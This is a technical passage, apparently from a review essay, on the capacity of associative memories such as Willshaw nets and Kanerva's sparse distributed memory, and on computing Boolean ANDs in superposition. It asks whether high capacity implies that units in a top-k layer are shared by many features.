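patterns. For n = 1024, going from pairs to groups of three multiplies this quantity by n/ln n, or about 148. It also multiplies the mean load by 148, since the patterns are no larger. Here, unlike in the change from dense to sparse patterns, each unit does take part in many more patterns. It can do so because it has many more connections. The number of possible connections rises from about 524,000 pairs to 178 million groups of three, a factor of 341, so the number of patterns per connection falls.

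Löwe and Vermet also let r grow with the size of the net, as κ ln n for some κ between 0 and 1. The capacity then grows faster than any fixed power of n. It equals, apart from a smaller factor, the number of possible patterns with about ln n active units, raised to the power κ. These nets use far more of the possible sparse patterns, but they need connections among groups of units, and the number of groups also grows faster than any fixed power of n.

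Sparseness still matters in these nets. For one version of the Gripon–Berrou net, Löwe and Vermet use many small blocks instead of a few large ones. With 1,000 blocks of seven units, the layer has 7,000 units, and every pattern activates a seventh of them. The capacity they prove is then on the order of 7^r patterns, which is only 343 for r = 3.

Like their result for the ordinary Willshaw net, these theorems cover only whether a given pattern is stable, not whether the network can repair a damaged cue.

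## Kanerva's sparse distributed memory

The Willshaw net holds many patterns only if they are already sparse, but much of what one might want to store is dense. In the 1980s Pentti Kanerva designed sparse distributed memory, originally as a model of human long-term memory. It turns each dense binary word into a sparse pattern of activity in a large hidden layer, which makes it more like a top-k layer than the earlier nets are.

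### Dense words and sparse activity

*Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) starts from an ordinary computer memory, which has one location for each possible address, or about a million locations with 20-bit addresses. This is impossible with 1,000-bit addresses, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Kanerva's memory keeps the million locations, called hard locations, and gives each one a fixed, random 1,000-bit address. *An Alternative Design for a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Jaeckel, 1989) explains that "sparse" in the name refers to this thin sampling of the possible addresses. The words themselves are not sparse, since each has about 500 ones.

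An incoming address almost never matches the address of a hard location exactly, so the memory activates every hard location whose address differs from the incoming one in at most a fixed number of bits, called the activation radius. Two random 1,000-bit words differ in 500 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a radius of 447 includes about 445 of the million locations.

The memory can be described as a neural network with three layers. The input layer holds the 1,000-bit address, the hidden layer has one unit for each hard location, and the output layer holds the data word, which may also have 1,000 bits. The connections from input to hidden units encode the fixed random addresses of the hard locations. Storing a word changes only the hidden-to-output connections, which are counters. The sparse code is the set of active hidden units, with n = 1,000,000 and k about 445.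 The number of active units varies from address to address, with a standard deviation of about 21, because the design fixes the radius rather than k.

To store a word, the memory changes the counters of every active location, adding one for each 1 in the word and subtracting one for each 0. *Sparse Distributed Memory Prototype* (Flynn, Kanerva and colleagues, 1988) gives the example of a location with eight counters, all starting at zero. After the location receives the word 10010011, its counters are +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1. After it then receives 10000011, they are +2, −2, −2, 0, −2, −2, +2, +2. The fourth counter is back at zero because the two words differ in that bit. At recall, the memory sums the counters of all active locations at each bit position and outputs a 1 wherever the total is positive.

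Another of their examples uses whole numbers up to 1,000 instead of long addresses. Hard locations sit at 5.5, 15.5, 25.5 and so on, and each responds to any address within 25 of its own. Storing the word 10101010 at address 139 writes it to the five locations from 115.5 to 155.5. Storing 11001011 at 169 writes it to the five from 145.5 to 185.5. A cue of 150 then activates the five locations from 125.5 to 165.5. Four of these contain the first word and three contain the second, so the output takes the first word's bit wherever the two differ. The memory therefore returns 10101010, the word whose address is nearer to the cue, although nothing was stored at 150 itself.

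This kind of voting can also recover a pattern that was never stored. Kanerva stored nine versions of a 256-bit picture of a circle, each with 20% noise, and used each version as its own address. Cueing the memory with a tenth noisy version retrieved a much cleaner circle, and cueing it again with that output retrieved an almost perfect one.

### Signal and noise

Kanerva calculates how often a recalled bit is correct when the cue is exactly the address used for storage. We write n for the number of hard locations and M for the number of stored words, which he calls M and T respectively. Let p = k/n be the probability that an address activates a given location, and suppose that the stored bit is a 1.

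The word being recalled contributes one vote to this bit's total from each active location, or pn votes on average, and these votes are the signal. Each of the other words was also written to some of these locations. Two random sets of pn locations share p²n on average, so each other word contributes about p²n votes. The other words' bits are random, so their votes cancel on average, but they still add noise.

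He treats the size of each overlap as an independent Poisson variable, for which the variance equals the mean. One other word then adds p²n + (p²n)² to the variance of the total. The number of active locations also varies, which adds another pn. The total variance is therefore approximately

$$\sigma^2 = pn + M\,p^2n\,(1 + p^2n).$$

Let R be the signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Dividing the variance by the square of the signal gives

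$$\frac{1}{R^2} = \frac{1}{pn} + \frac{M}{n} + p^2M.$$

A larger p reduces 1/(pn), since more locations vote for the right word, but it increases p²M, since the other words overlap more with it. The derivative with respect to p is zero at

$$p = (2nM)^{-1/3}.$$

The sample memory has a million locations and 10,000 stored words, so the best p is 0.000368, which activates 368 locations. The radius must be a whole number of bits. A radius of 446 activates 354 locations on average, and a radius of 447 activates 445. Kanerva chooses 447.

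With 445 active locations, the right word contributes 445 votes. Each of the other 9,999 words shares about 0.2 of these locations on average, so together they contribute about 2,000 votes. These mostly cancel, leaving noise with a standard deviation of 53. The signal is 8.4 times the noise, so the memory almost never gets a bit wrong. The ratio is practically the same for 368 locations, so the exact radius matters little.

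If n grows while M/n stays fixed, the terms 1/(pn) and p²M both shrink to zero at the best p. This leaves R² = n/M, or

$$M = \frac{n}{R^2}.$$

For 99.9% of bits to be correct, R must be 3.09, which gives a limit of 0.105n words. Because the sample memory is finite, it can hold slightly fewer, 0.096n or 96,000 words, with about one wrong bit in each recalled word of 1,000 bits. At 99% accuracy, the limit would be about 0.18n. Kanerva recommends storing only 1% to 5% as many words as there are hard locations, which leaves room for errors in the cue.

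The simple rule for setting the counters keeps this capacity low. *Kernel Memory Networks* (Iatropoulos, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) estimates that the best possible weights would raise it to about 2n words, the same as Gardner's bound for dense patterns. This is roughly twenty times what the memory stores at 99.9% accuracy.

### How many words each location stores

The unit load here is the number of words stored in a hard location, and its mean, Mk/n, equals pM. Substituting Kanerva's best p gives

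$$\text{mean unit load} = \frac{M}{(2nM)^{1/3}} = \left(\frac{M^2}{2n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

This calculation from his formula gives the following figures for a million locations. The fourth column assumes that loads follow a Poisson distribution.

| Words stored (M) | Best number of active locations (k) | Mean unit load | Locations with two or more words | Signal-to-noise ratio (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
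| 1,000 | 794 | 0.8 | 19% | 18.6 |
| 10,000 | 368 | 3.7 | 88% | 8.4 |
| 50,000 | 215 | 11 | over 99% | 4.2 |
| 96,000 | 173 | 17 | over 99% | 3.1 |

The mean load is below one when M is less than √(2n), or about 1,400 words for this memory. Even then, some locations are shared because the words are distributed at random. With 1,000 words, 45% of the locations are empty and 19% contain more than one word.

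A load of 17 is far smaller than the 34,000 in Willshaw's net of a million units. In Kanerva's memory, M is at most about 0.1n, so the mean load Mk/n is at most about a tenth of k. If M stays at a tenth of n, the load grows only as the cube root of n, reaching about 170 for a billion locations.

The low load also explains why small counters are enough. With 17 words in a location, about half the bits in any position are ones, so the counter usually stays near zero, with a standard deviation of about four. Kanerva suggests a range of −15 to 15.

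Words share hard locations even though, with 96,000 words, there are more than ten locations for each. Each word activates about 173 locations, and their addresses are fixed before any word arrives, so no group of locations can be reserved for one word.

Capacity can also be proportional to n when memories share no units. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* describes a two-layer network that Krotov and Hopfield proposed in 2021. Only one hidden unit wins each competition, so each hidden unit encodes one memory and the number of memories grows linearly with the number of hidden units. The paper's model replaces this competition with a threshold, so several hidden units can together represent one memory.

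### Three claims about capacity

In Kanerva's analysis, the memory's capacity is proportional to the number of hard locations. James Keeler found that the memory is no more efficient per connection than a Hopfield net, while Philip Chou proved that its capacity can grow exponentially. The three results are all correct and differ because they hold different quantities fixed.

| Result | What stays fixed | What grows | Capacity |
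|---|---|---|---|
| Kanerva | Word length and accuracy, with an exact cue | Number of hard locations, n | About 0.1n words at 99.9% accuracy |
| Keeler | Accuracy of each bit | Number of adjustable connections | About 0.1 bits per connection at 99.9% accuracy |
| Chou | Fraction of wrong bits in the cue | Address length, with n growing exponentially | Exponential in the address length |

A Hopfield net has one unit for each bit of a word, so a net for 1,000-bit words has only 1,000 units and a million connections. *Comparison Between Sparsely Distributed Memory and Hopfield-type Neural Network Models* (Keeler, 1986) gives the capacity of such a net as about n/R² words too, but with n limited to the word length. At 99.9% accuracy, that is about 105 words. The sample memory holds 96,000 words, but its adjustable connections are a billion counters, a thousand times as many as the Hopfield net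 has, so the two store almost the same amount per connection. Keeler found the same agreement for versions of both models with connections among more than two units.

A counter from −15 to 15 needs five bits, so the sample memory stores only about 0.02 bits per bit of hardware. Keeler's *Capacity for Patterns and Sequences in Kanerva's SDM* reports that reducing each counter to its sign gives about 0.07 bits per one-bit connection, roughly a tenth of the Willshaw net's limit of 0.69.

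Growth in proportion to n can't continue forever if the address length stays the same, since there are only so many addresses. Chou (1987), in *The Capacity of the Kanerva Associative Memory is Exponential*, therefore lets the address length L grow as well. Suppose a memory must return the right word even when a fraction δ of the cue's bits are wrong. All addresses within δL bits of a stored address must then return that address's word. There are about $2^{h(\delta)L}$ of them, where

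$$h(\delta) = -\delta\log_2\delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta).$$

There are 2^L addresses altogether, so for large L the number of different words can grow no faster than

$$2^{(1-h(\delta))L}.$$

This is another packing bound, with dense addresses in place of k-of-n patterns. Chou proves that the memory can reach this growth rate if the number of hard locations also grows exponentially and the activation radius is chosen correctly. With exact cues, his result shows that the number of words grows at the same exponential rate as the number of locations, which is consistent with the proportional growth that Kanerva and Keeler found.

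If 10% of the cue's bits may be wrong, his formulas give a best radius of about 0.076L. The number of words then grows as about $2^{0.53L}$, and the number of hard locations needed grows as about $2^{0.77L}$. Adding 100 bits to the address therefore multiplies the number of words by about 2⁵³ and the number of locations by about 2⁷⁷. These growth rates leave out slower factors that could matter a great deal for a memory of a particular size.

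The same formulas imply that the mean unit load shrinks as $2^{-0.08L}$, so a typical hard location holds no words even though the number of stored words grows exponentially. This is because the activation radius, 0.076L, is smaller than the error that the memory tolerates, 0.1L. The regions within 0.1L of the stored addresses hardly overlap, so few hard locations can lie within the activation radius of two stored addresses. The sample memory uses a much wider radius, 0.447L, so its locations are more likely to hold several words.

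Chou also points out that the hidden layer cannot add information to the address. With 445 active units out of a million, there are about 2⁵⁶⁰⁰ hidden patterns, but at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them can occur because there are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit inputs.

### Sharing among similar and unrelated inputs

In Kanerva's memory, similar inputs share more hidden units than dissimilar ones because each hard location responds to a neighbourhood of addresses, whereas random patterns in the Willshaw net share units only by chance. Jaeckel gives the average number of locations that two 1,000-bit addresses both activate. His figures are for a million locations and a radius of 451, at which each address activates about 1,000 locations. The last column is for his own alternative design.

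| Bits in which the addresses differ | Shared locations, Kanerva's design | Shared locations, Jaeckel's design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 977 |
| 1 | 894 | 967 |
| 10 | 743 | 883 |
| 50 | 445 | 583 |
| 100 | 267 | 339 |
| 200 | 97 | 104 |
| 300 | 30 | 27 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.9 |

Unrelated addresses differ in about 500 bits and share one location on average, as expected for two random sets of 1,000 out of a million. Addresses that differ in 100 bits share 267. Iatropoulos and colleagues show that, in the limit of infinitely many hard locations, the shared fraction depends only on the distance between the two addresses. Recall is then a vote among the stored words, weighted by how close their addresses are to the cue.

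Even so, the words stored in one location usually have little in common. In the sample memory, an address can activate a location while differing from the location's address in 447 bits. Two random addresses that activate the same location differ in about 494 bits, only slightly fewer than the 500 expected of any two random addresses. With random data, each location therefore responds to several unrelated words, but it would respond to related ones if the data formed tight clusters and few other words fell within its radius.

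The memory can tolerate a noisy cue because similar inputs share locations, but the noise greatly reduces its capacity. A cue with 100 wrong bits activates only 267 of the 1,000 locations that hold the right word, while the noise from unrelated words stays the same. Jaeckel calculates that the memory can then hold about 6,400 words if 99% of bits must be correct. With an exact cue, the same equation gives about 92,000.

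Sharing locations does harm if similar addresses must return unrelated words. Suppose all the stored addresses differ from one another in about 200 bits instead of 500. Any two then share 97 locations instead of one. By the same equation, the memory can hold only about 20 words, even with exact cues. The few locations in use are overcrowded, but the mean unit load is only 0.02 because most of the million locations are too far from the data to be active.

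For data that form one cluster, Keeler suggests drawing the hard addresses from the same distribution as the inputs and reducing the radius until the usual number of locations is active. This spreads the inputs over many more locations. If the data form several clusters, the radius has to vary between inputs to keep the number of active locations constant.

That last step is close to a top-k rule, which activates the k hard locations nearest to the input. Keeler notes that such a rule is easy to build and removes variation in signal strength. In the sample memory with 445 active locations, this would raise the signal-to-noise ratio from 8.4 to about 9.1. Researchers later trained a top-k network based on this model.

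The hidden units can also use a simpler test than distance. In Jaeckel's design, each hard location checks only ten randomly chosen bits of the address and turns on if all ten have the required values. A random address passes with probability 1/1,024. Nearby addresses share more locations than in the original design, and distant ones share about as many or slightly fewer. With 100 wrong bits in the cue, the memory can hold about 12,000 words, compared with 6,400 in the original design.

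Another of Jaeckel's designs is for sparse addresses, such as those with 100 ones in 1,000 bits. Each hard location is connected to three input units and turns on if all three are active, which happens for about one address in a thousand. Kanerva compares this with the cerebellum, where granule cells are very numerous and each receives input from only three to five fibres. In *A Sparse Distributed Memory based upon N-of-M Codes*, Furber, Bainbridge and colleagues combine a similar first layer with a Willshaw-type store, using k-of-n patterns and binary connections.

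### A resemblance to attention

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, use attention to combine information from different parts of their input. Attention compares a query vector with a set of key vectors and returns a weighted average of the corresponding value vectors. The weight of each value is proportional to exp(β × the inner product of the query and its key), so a larger β puts more of the weight on the closest keys.

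*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) matches the query to the cue, the keys to the stored addresses and the values to the stored words. Attention uses exponential weights, while Kanerva's memory weights each stored word by the number of locations its address shares with the cue. For nearby addresses, this number falls roughly exponentially with distance. In Jaeckel's figures, it drops by about 40% for every 50 bits between distances of 50 and 200.

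The match requires unit-length vectors, so that their inner product determines the distance between them, and a β fitted to the activation radius. It fails for distant addresses, where the number of shared locations can drop to zero but an exponential stays positive, though those addresses have little weight. Bricken and Pehlevan examined transformers trained for translation with scaled queries and keys. Training produced β values between 10 and 25, within the range that corresponds to good activation radii for random patterns. They inferred β less directly for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and those values were largely consistent with the translation results.

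The comparison with a typical attention layer uses 64-bit addresses and assumes a hard location at each of the 2⁶⁴ possible addresses. With so many locations, the calculation depends only on the size of each overlap, not on individual hidden units. The resemblance is therefore in how the memory weights its stored words at recall, and it doesn't indicate how many features a unit in a trained layer will serve.

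## Storing patterns compared with computing on features

An associative memory returns patterns that it has already stored. A hidden layer in a trained network must also produce new features from the ones it receives. From "in French" and "a question", for example, it might have to compute "a question in French", which is present only when both of the others are. This is the logical AND of two features. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 for features that are present and 0 for absent ones, a single unit can compute it as

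$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

which is 1 when both features are present and otherwise 0, since ReLU removes negative values. A layer with one such unit for every AND has only monosemantic units, but 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs. Overlapping codes could save units, as they do in a memory, if the layer can compute with them.

### Reading an AND and passing it on

Reading an AND from overlapping codes is not much harder than reading a single feature. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many units a layer needs when each feature has a random direction and s of the m features are present. For ten features present out of 10,000, their leading-order formulas give about 410 units for reading every feature correctly on almost every input, and about 1,150 for reading the AND of every pair. Reading the ANDs takes at most four times as many units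 as reading the features, and the ratio approaches one when the features far outnumber those present. As with reading single features, a guarantee for every possible combination requires many more units, on the order of s² log m.

The error criterion also matters. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, all 4,096 trials had no errors, although the expected number of errors per trial was about 3 × 10¹⁹. Extremely rare cases produce so many wrong outputs at once that they dominate the average.

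The 1,150 units in the example hold only the input features. Each AND also has its own readout unit, which adds 50 million more. If the results are to feed another layer of the same width, they have to fit back into n units. The weights must also specify which features to combine and which output code represents each result, neither of which is necessary in a layer that only represents features.

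### Counting the possible tasks

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives a lower bound from this need for instructions. Each task is specified by a list of m′ pairs of input features, and the network must output the AND of each pair in the order of the list. The same architecture has to handle every possible list, so only its parameters (the weights and offsets) can determine which ANDs it computes and in what order.

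The proof imagines that Alice wants to send Bob a message. They number all the possible tasks in advance. Alice finds the task whose number matches her message and sends Bob the parameters of a network that performs it. Bob runs the network on every allowed input, works out which task it performs, and so recovers the message. If the parameters usually took fewer bits than the message, Alice and Bob could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible. A set of m′ pairs can appear in m′! different orders, so for almost all orders the parameters need at least

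$$\log_2(m'!) \approx m' \log_2 m'$$

bits. If the network has a fixed number of n × n weight matrices and each weight holds a bounded number of bits, n must be at least of order √(m′ log m′).

The table applies this to a single n × n matrix of one-bit weights. The middle column uses the formula for random binary codes, with two features present and one false alarm per hundred inputs.

| Number of features | Units needed to represent them | Minimum units needed to compute them |
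|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 58 | 345 |
| 1,000,000 | 77 | 4,300 |
| 100,000,000 | 96 | 50,100 |

Multiplying the number of features, m, by 100 adds only 19 units to the middle column, which grows as log m, but multiplies the last column by about 12.

The bound still holds if the network makes mistakes. Adler and Shavit choose a set of tasks that differ from each other on more than twice the permitted fraction of inputs, so Bob can identify the right task despite the errors. For 10,000 outputs, allowing errors on 10% of inputs lowers the requirement from about 118,000 bits to 92,000. The inputs in this argument are the m′ combinations that each turn on one of the listed ANDs. This choice matters because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a network that always outputs zero is right for most pairs of inputs if the list contains only a small fraction of all pairs.

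Much of the bound comes from requiring the outputs in a particular order. The version of Adler and Shavit's paper presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, also covers networks that may give the results in any order. If the task is to compute 10,000 of the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features, specifying the set without its order takes about 70,700 bits instead of 118,000. If the task includes every pair, there is only one possible set, so the argument gives no bound.

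### A network that nearly reaches the bound

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes any list of m′ ANDs with on the order of √m′ log m′ units, which is within a factor of √(log m′) of the lower bound. The network has a fixed number of layers and requires that at most two input features be present.

The network is easier to understand on a simpler task, replacing each of m features with another according to a fixed list. Each feature has a random code of about log m units. For each replacement, the network adds connections from the units of the old feature's code to those of the new feature's code. This is heteroassociation with m stored pairs, but the connections add up, as in Amari's net, instead of switching on once.

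Let w be the code weight. A unit belongs to about mw/n of the new codes. For each of them, the old code shares about w²/n units with the code of a feature that is present. After dividing by w, this contributes w/n to the unit's input, so the total interference from one present feature is about

$$\frac{mw^2}{n^2}.$$

With w near log m, the interference is small if n is a large enough multiple of √m log m. The network then rounds each unit to 0 or 1, which removes this interference before it can build up across layers.

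To compute ANDs, the network gives each output a random code and sends both of its input features to the units of that code. Suppose A AND B has the code 123, and C AND D has the code 345. If A and B are present, units 1, 2 and 3 each receive two inputs. An offset of −1 leaves each at 1, so the average is 1 over the first code and 1/3 over the second. If A and C are present instead, only unit 3 receives two inputs, and both averages are 1/3. A threshold of 1/2 gives the right answers in both cases.

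The network has fewer units than outputs, so it cannot apply this threshold directly to the averages. Instead, it gives each output a new code, sums the codes weighted by the averages, and rounds the n units. Averaging and recoding are both linear, so they combine into a single n × n matrix.

This method fails for features that affect many outputs, because their connections overlap with those of other features too often by chance. Adler and Shavit therefore treat a feature differently if it affects more than m′^(1/4) outputs, which is ten when m′ is 10,000. Each such feature has one code for all its ANDs, and the network reads the AND of two such features from the units their codes share. Pairing a frequently used feature with a rarely used one requires a mixture of the two methods. In part of that mixture, a special unit switches off the outputs when two very frequently used features are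 present.

The special unit makes the construction fail when three features are present. To handle s features, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the network and assign each feature at random to half of them. With enough copies, every pair of the features present will appear in some copy without the others. This multiplies the number of units by about s2ˢ log m. The factor s2ˢ is 10,240 for ten features and about 140 billion for 32, so the method is useful only when very few features are present.

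*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives another construction that avoids this exponential growth. Its networks have many layers and compute m features per layer. They need about m^(2/3)s² units, ignoring logarithmic factors, and can make errors on a negligible fraction of inputs. The number of units then grows faster with m but much more slowly with s.

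Researchers have not fully settled why the capacities of the two constructions grow at different rates with m. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the near-quadratic capacity of Adler and Shavit's network to thresholding after each stage. Shi and colleagues argue that exact readout alone cannot explain the differences between published bounds, because thresholding an approximate readout also gives exact Boolean answers.

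### The resemblance to Willshaw's limit

Solving the lower bound for m′ shows that n units can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The construction reaches about n²/(log n)², and the number of patterns Willshaw's net can store scales the same way.

| Task for n units | Number of features or patterns |
|---|---|
| Represent features, with a fixed number present | Exponential in n |
| Store pairs of patterns in Willshaw's net | Order n²/(log n)² |
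| Compute any list of ANDs, by Adler and Shavit's construction | Order n²/(log n)² |
| Compute any list of ANDs, upper limit | Order n²/log n |

Storage and computation both depend on about n² connections, each holding a bounded amount of information. The logarithms differ because a random pattern with log₂ n active units carries about (log₂ n)² bits, whereas an output's place in a list takes only about log₂ m′ bits, or roughly 2 log₂ n.

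By the counting argument, a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of one-bit weights can compute at most about 71,000 ANDs in any chosen order, almost ten times the 7,270 pairs that Willshaw's net stores in a matrix of that size. Willshaw's net uses about 144 connections per pair, whereas a network that used every weight perfectly would need only about 15 per AND, because specifying an output's place in the order takes about 15 bits.

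Adler and Shavit's construction falls short of the upper limit by a factor of log n. Like Willshaw's net, it uses random codes with about log n active units. Its interference, mw²/n², equals the average number of stored pairs that use each connection in Willshaw's net, which determines how full that net is. Keeping this quantity constant gives each unit a mean load of order n/log n in both systems.

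But the analogy has limits, because a memory can treat its patterns as unrelated entries, while a network that computes ANDs must respond correctly to every allowed combination of features. A memory could do this with a lookup table, but for 1,000 features with two present, the table would need 499,500 entries, even to compute only a hundred ANDs. The AND network avoids most of these entries by using the same few connections to detect whether a result is present or absent.

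Willshaw's limit is for one storage rule with random patterns, while the limit from the counting argument holds for any architecture that must handle all the tasks in a large family. That second limit doesn't apply to a network built for one particular task, which may need far fewer units.

### Computing every AND at once

The clearest example of a single task that a small network can do is what Hänni and colleagues call universal AND, which makes the AND of every pair of m features readable from one hidden layer. In their construction, each hidden unit receives a small random subset of the inputs and turns on if at least two of them are present. Averaging the units connected to both features in a pair gives an estimate of their AND. Other features can also turn on some of these units, but when few features are present, the average stays close to the right answer.

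For a fixed number of features present and a fixed error, the number of hidden units needed grows only as a power of log m if each input feature has its own coordinate, and roughly as √m if the input features already have overlapping directions. These rates describe very large networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the term (log₂ m)⁸ in the first result is about 25 billion before constant factors. Using one hidden unit for each pair of features would take 500 billion units.

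Both rates are below Adler and Shavit's lower bound, but Shi and colleagues explain why they don't contradict it. Universal AND is always the same task, so the parameters don't have to select it from many others. The count of hidden units also leaves out the weights needed to read all the ANDs.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the ANDs readable. Being able to read an AND from a layer therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

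### The circuit that training found

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on universal AND to see whether it would learn the sparse construction. The network had 100 inputs, one per feature, and usually 1,000 hidden ReLU units, followed by a linear layer that read out the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs. Each training example had exactly three features present. Because most ANDs are zero, Newgas weighted the errors to give equal total weight to pairs with neither feature present, pairs with one and pairs with both.

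The network learned a dense solution rather than the sparse construction. Every hidden unit had a substantial weight from every input and contributed to every output. The weights into each unit took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no apparent pattern to which inputs had which.

For any two features, the hidden units therefore fall into four groups by the signs of their two weights. The table shows the activity of a unit in each group when the offset is 0.05 and no other feature is present.

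| Features present | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by four gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND of the two features. Other combinations of these columns give the other logical functions of the two. The third feature present adds noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over hundreds of units.

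Newgas estimates that the variance of this error is proportional to s²/n. For the sparse construction, the estimate is s/(√n (log m)²), so the dense circuit does better if n is large enough compared with s. The comparison relies on approximations that Newgas did not prove, and it is of little use for understanding the network in the experiment, because at that size even the sparse construction would be dense. With 100 inputs and 1,000 units, it would connect each unit to each input with probability (log m)²/√n, which is about 0.67 if the logarithm is natural.

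Newgas found the same kind of circuit in networks with enough hidden units to give every AND its own, so a shortage of units does not fully explain the sharing. Part of the reason may be weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, which favours spreading a computation over many units. Training may also have changed the network less than the tidy weights suggest. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the pattern of readout weights was similar. The learned two-valued weights reduced the error by only a constant factor compared with the random ones.

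With ten or more features present, the network often failed to learn the circuit, especially when it had no more hidden units than inputs. It sometimes output a scaled sum of each AND's two features, about 0.4 for each one present, instead of computing the AND.

The experiment does not test Adler and Shavit's limit, because the inputs and outputs did not have to share units and the readout had a million or more weights at the usual size. Other training tasks have produced circuits closer to the theory. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports output codes like Adler and Shavit's in small trained networks. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) finds that the error measure can determine whether features share units.

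Newgas's hidden layer also had no limit on how many units could be active. With the weights in the example, a unit is active only if all three features present have positive weights into it, which is true of about 42% of units. A top-k layer of 1,000 units with k = 32 would switch off more than nine-tenths of these, so it could not use this circuit unchanged.

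## Whether high capacity implies that units are shared

In an associative memory, high capacity and high unit load go together because the memory holds many unrelated patterns in connections between pairs of units. To reach the same conclusion about the features of a top-k layer, one needs four premises:

1. The layer has to represent more features than it has units.
2. It uses several units for each feature.
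3. The features behave like independent random patterns.
4. Training moves the layer towards codes that use the available capacity.

Together, these premises imply that a typical unit is shared by many features. They hold by design in Willshaw's net, because the theorist chooses the patterns and adds them until the net is full. Nobody chooses the patterns or their number in a trained layer, so each premise needs its own evidence there.

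### Many activity patterns without shared units

A much larger layer can also show many patterns while every unit stays monosemantic, as with the six units that each stood for one feature. If n = 4096, k = 64 and each unit stands for a different feature, the layer can show every possible 64-of-4096 pattern, about 7.5 × 10¹⁴¹. Each unit is on in about 10¹⁴⁰ of them, always for the same feature.

This code already uses every possible pattern of 64 active units, so no other code with 64 active units can produce more. A large number of activity patterns is therefore not evidence that units are shared. Willshaw's limit doesn't apply here, because it covers patterns that a network stores in its connections and recalls from fragments, and this layer only has to produce its patterns.

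Sharing units lets a layer code more features, but it can reduce the number of combinations that the layer distinguishes, because fewer features can be present at once. Suppose the same layer codes 40,000 features with four units each, so that 16 features use all 64 active units. There are about 2²⁰⁰ ways to choose 16 features out of 40,000, but about 2⁴⁷¹ ways to choose 64 units out of 4,096.

### More features than units

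Once features outnumber units, they cannot all have units of their own. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use this pigeonhole argument to explain polysemantic units, and so does the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The argument assumes that the layer represents every feature, but a layer can leave some out.

If a layer with 4,096 units has to represent 40,000 features, one unit per feature is not enough, because each unit would stand for about ten features, and those features would have identical codes. Two units per feature are enough to give each feature a different code, because 4,096 units form 8.4 million different pairs. But using more units per feature means that fewer features can be active at once, since s features with w units each need about sw active units and the layer allows only k.

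The table gives the results for random codes when the features present fill the budget, including the number of ghosts (false alarms).

| Features (m) | Units per feature (w) | Mean unit load | Features present (s) | Ghosts per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 64 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 10 | 64 | 620 |
| 40,000 | 2 | 20 | 32 | 10 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 39 | 16 | 0.002 |
| 40,000 | 8 | 78 | 8 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

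The long list of features favours longer codes, but the small budget limits their length. Four units per feature are enough to keep ghosts to about one in 400 inputs if no more than 16 features are present. If inputs usually contain 64 features, the layer must either make many errors or give 4,096 features a unit each and drop the other 35,904.

If the layer keeps 4,096 of the 40,000 features, how much it loses depends on how common the other features are. If all the features are equally frequent, the 4,096 it keeps account for 10% of occurrences. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as it roughly is for words in a language, the 4,096 most common features account for 80%.

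There is good evidence that language models represent more features than a layer has units. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million hidden units, on activity from the middle of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. About 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million of these units were active at least once over a sample of ten million tokens. Even the smallest of these counts far exceeds the number of units in a typical language model layer, which is in the thousands or tens of thousands.

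But these counts depend on the autoencoder. A larger one found more features in the same model, perhaps partly because it divided them more finely, since Shi and colleagues note that autoencoders can split one feature into several units. Features can also outnumber the language model's units without outnumbering the autoencoder's. The largest autoencoder still missed features although 22 million of its units were silent, so it wasn't short of units.

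Even if the premise is true, most units may still be monosemantic. Suppose the layer of 4,096 units gives each of 3,826 common features its own unit. The remaining 270 units form 36,315 pairs, enough to give each of the other 36,174 features its own pair. A reader can identify every feature if at most one of these rarer features is present at a time. The layer then represents all 40,000 features, yet 93% of its units are monosemantic. The other 7% serve about 268 features each, which raises the mean load to about 19 even though most units serve only one feature.

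### Several units per feature

Accuracy gives a reason to use several units per feature. Since the false-alarm rate is about $(k/n)^w$ when the budget is full, keeping the average number of ghosts below δ requires a code weight of at least

$$w = \frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{\ln(n/k)}.$$

For the layer with 40,000 features and one ghost allowed per hundred inputs, the formula gives 3.7, so four units are enough. The formula applies to random codes and to a reader who looks only at which units are on. A reader who also uses the units' values may need fewer units.

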